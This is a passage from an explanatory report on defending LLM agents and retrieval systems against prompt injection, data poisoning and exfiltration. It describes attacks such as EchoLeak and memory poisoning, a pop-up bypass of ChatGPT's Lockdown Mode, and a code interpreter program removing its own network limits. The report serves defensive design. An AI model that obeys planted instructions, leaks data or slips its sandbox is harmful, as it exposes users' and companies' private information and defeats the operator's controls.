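and it may send $z$ to person $u$ only if $u\in A(z)$. For example, if only Anna and the payroll office may read a salary record, and only Anna and the supplier may read the supplier's email, then only Anna may read a text that combines them. The system would refuse to put that text in a web address on the supplier's server, whatever the email asked for.

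Applied strictly, this rule can block a lot of ordinary work, because most useful answers combine sources. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes more permissive versions, which let an agent read untrusted data but block particular dangerous uses. Other designs check each action against a written policy. The user can write the policy, or another language model can generate it from the user's request. Using a model saves effort, but it may permit too much if it misinterprets the request.

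Agents complete fewer tasks under these designs. A fixed plan works for the delivery date example, but an assistant can't plan all its actions in advance if the user asks it to do whatever a customer's email requests. The actions would then depend on the email's contents, which the design prevents. Task Shield, a less strict defence, checks as the agent works whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goal. On AgentDojo, it held the attack success rate to 2.07 per cent while the agent completed 69.79 per cent of tasks. Agents also fail some tasks without a defence, so Task Shield didn't cause all the failures.

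When an assistant saves notes between requests, a planted sentence might have no immediate effect but enter a saved summary that the assistant later trusts. *SPA* (2026) deals with this by producing a complete plan before any tool runs and keeping the labels attached to saved material. *SPA* also introduced a version of AgentDojo with several linked requests, which exposed both delayed attacks and the drawbacks of strict enforcement.

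David C relays a simpler rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A model that had read a stranger's email could do only what the company would let the stranger do. This would have stopped EchoLeak, because the stranger had no right to read the employee's files. The rule would also stop the assistant from comparing a supplier's email with an internal contract in one step, the kind of task companies buy these products for.

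### Controlling who reads and who adds

For retrieval, the platform should search only the passages that the person asking may read. If $D$ is the whole knowledge base, the search for user $u$ should cover

$$D_u=\{p\in D : u\in A(p)\}$$

and rank only those. Checking permissions after the ranking also keeps forbidden passages from the model, but it can ruin the answer. If four of the top five passages are forbidden, the model receives one, even though other permitted passages may rank sixth and seventh. The platform also needs current permissions, because an index that copied them last month would still serve someone who has since changed departments.

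The access check failed in Open WebUI, which passed the right filter to databases that did not apply it. Even a correct check would not have stopped EchoLeak, which used only data that the employee was allowed to read. The check does limit the loss to what one employee can access, but this helps little when the victim has broad access, as a chief executive might.

Some information is harder to protect because the platform is allowed to use it in an answer but must not reveal it. Xu and colleagues classed 16 of the 64 attack papers in their survey as describing attempts to infer or recover private content, often by asking many questions. Each question may look harmless, and checking passages one at a time doesn't show how much someone has pieced together.

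The operator can defend against poisoning by recording where each passage came from and restricting who can add to the index. A useful record would include the source, the account that added the passage, the date and the original file. An operator who found one false passage could remove everything else added by the same account. The platform could also show the source with the answer, or exclude outside material from sensitive searches. For example, an assistant that answers questions about suppliers' bank details could search the accounting records but not the mailbox.

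These records help least when a false passage comes from a trusted source, such as an employee with editing rights or a website that an attacker has taken over. But they don't require the platform to recognise that a passage is false, which the detectors tested against poisoning struggled to do. Xu and colleagues argue that injection filters and model training can't prevent poisoning by themselves. They also found that 31 attack papers cover attacks on questions the attacker doesn't know in advance, or on whatever private content repeated questions turn up, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such broad targets.

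### Closing the way out

The platform can stop many data thefts by refusing to load outside images automatically. Users lose little, since answers about company documents rarely need an image from an outside server. Links are harder to block because people want to click them. The platform can remove links to unknown sites, or show the full address and ask the user before opening it, though a user may not recognise stolen data in a long address.

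Operators can also restrict browsers and servers to a list of approved addresses. The list has to be narrow. Willison points out that Copilot's list allowed every server under Microsoft's Teams domain, including the one that EchoLeak used as a relay. ReLeak later showed that browser rules don't cover requests from the company's servers, so those requests need a separate list, enforced by the network.

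OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT is an optional setting that restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables features such as live browsing, agent mode and file downloads. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that Check Point Research found a way to bypass it. ChatGPT can preview a web page inside a sandbox that prompts the user before contacting outside servers, but pop-up windows could open outside the sandbox, where its limits did not apply. OpenAI fixed the flaw on its servers.

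The bypass is a reason to test such limits thoroughly, but not to abandon them, because a missing restriction on pop-ups is a specific mistake that engineers can find and correct. The setting removes features many people want, so it is most useful to those with unusually sensitive data.

### Containing the software that opens files

A platform that accepts files from outsiders should assume that some will exploit a parser or decoder. It can run each parser or decoder in a separate process that has no network connection and can access only the file it is reading, a temporary folder and a fixed amount of memory. The way the attacks on Unstructured, Tika and vLLM worked suggests what this isolation would have changed.

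| Flaw | Likely result with isolation |
|---|---|
| Unstructured's attachment names | The file lands in a temporary folder that the platform deletes |
| Tika's PDF forms | The parser finds no other files to read and can't contact internal servers |
| vLLM's video decoder | The attacker's program runs without credentials or a network connection |
| vLLM's oversized recordings | The decoder reaches its memory limit and stops, while the server keeps running |

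For the last two, the operator would have to move decoding out of the model server. Isolation also can't guarantee that the extracted text matches the file, because an attacker who controls the parser controls what it returns. Parsing each file in a fresh process would at least prevent one customer's document from affecting the next customer's.

Limits on a program have to be outside that program. In Copilot's code interpreter, a program could remove the settings that kept it off the internet. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a stronger arrangement, built to test browser agents on imitation websites. The browser runs in gVisor, an isolated sandbox that captures its network connections and sends them to a local proxy. An operator could use the same structure to control what a browser contacts in real use.

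Open WebUI's repeated redirect flaws are the best argument for sending all web requests through one piece of code. That code should look up the host name once, check every IP address returned, and connect only to an address it has checked. It should repeat these steps for each redirect. A browser makes many requests by itself, so the operator needs a proxy to apply the same checks to them. If a flaw turns up later, the maintainers can fix it in one place instead of five. But a mistake in the shared code would affect every feature, so it should be tested more than any of the separate versions were.

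### Better models or less authority?

Some people expect better models to make successful injection rare enough to manage, much as companies live with a small amount of phishing. Recent figures support this view. The success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent in the Opus 4.8 card to 2.0 per cent in the Opus 5 card, which came out less than two months later. A better model also protects every feature at once, including those nobody has written a policy for.

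Others argue that only limits on the system's authority can contain the problem. David C compares the model to a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software by checking who made the request, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" because, unlike a database, it can't keep instructions separate from data. He therefore wants ordinary code, rather than another model, to restrict what the system can do.

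*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also treats the separation of instructions from data as an unsolved research problem. It leaves open how to define the separation precisely and whether anyone could build a practical model that provably respects it. Operating systems have rules for which new instructions a program may run, but agents have no equivalent. OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

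Low success rates are less reassuring when attacks are easy to repeat. If an attacker sent one message to each of 1,000 companies, and the messages worked as often as a single attempt on Opus 5 did in the benchmark, about two would succeed, or about five at Opus 4.8's rate. Most criminals are probably less skilled than the people who write benchmark attacks, but they can copy a method once someone publishes it. PYMNTS similarly describes an earlier 1 per cent result for Anthropic's browser agent as a meaningful risk.

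Limiting an assistant's authority is more important when it can send data out, move money or change records. Limits fail too, as Lockdown Mode did, but they still apply when the model has been fooled. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls as well, because attackers usually need several attempts and the early failures can reveal them. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, he thinks that system may be a poor use for a language model.

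He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when most websites depended on databases and few had adequate protection. Safer defaults became common only after a decade of data theft. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, already ranks prompt injection first among the risks to LLM applications.

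Limiting what the assistant is allowed to do does very little to prevent false answers, because it needs no special permission to repeat a planted notice period. A better model might detect that the planted period conflicts with the real one. Otherwise, the company depends on an employee to check the clause in the contract.
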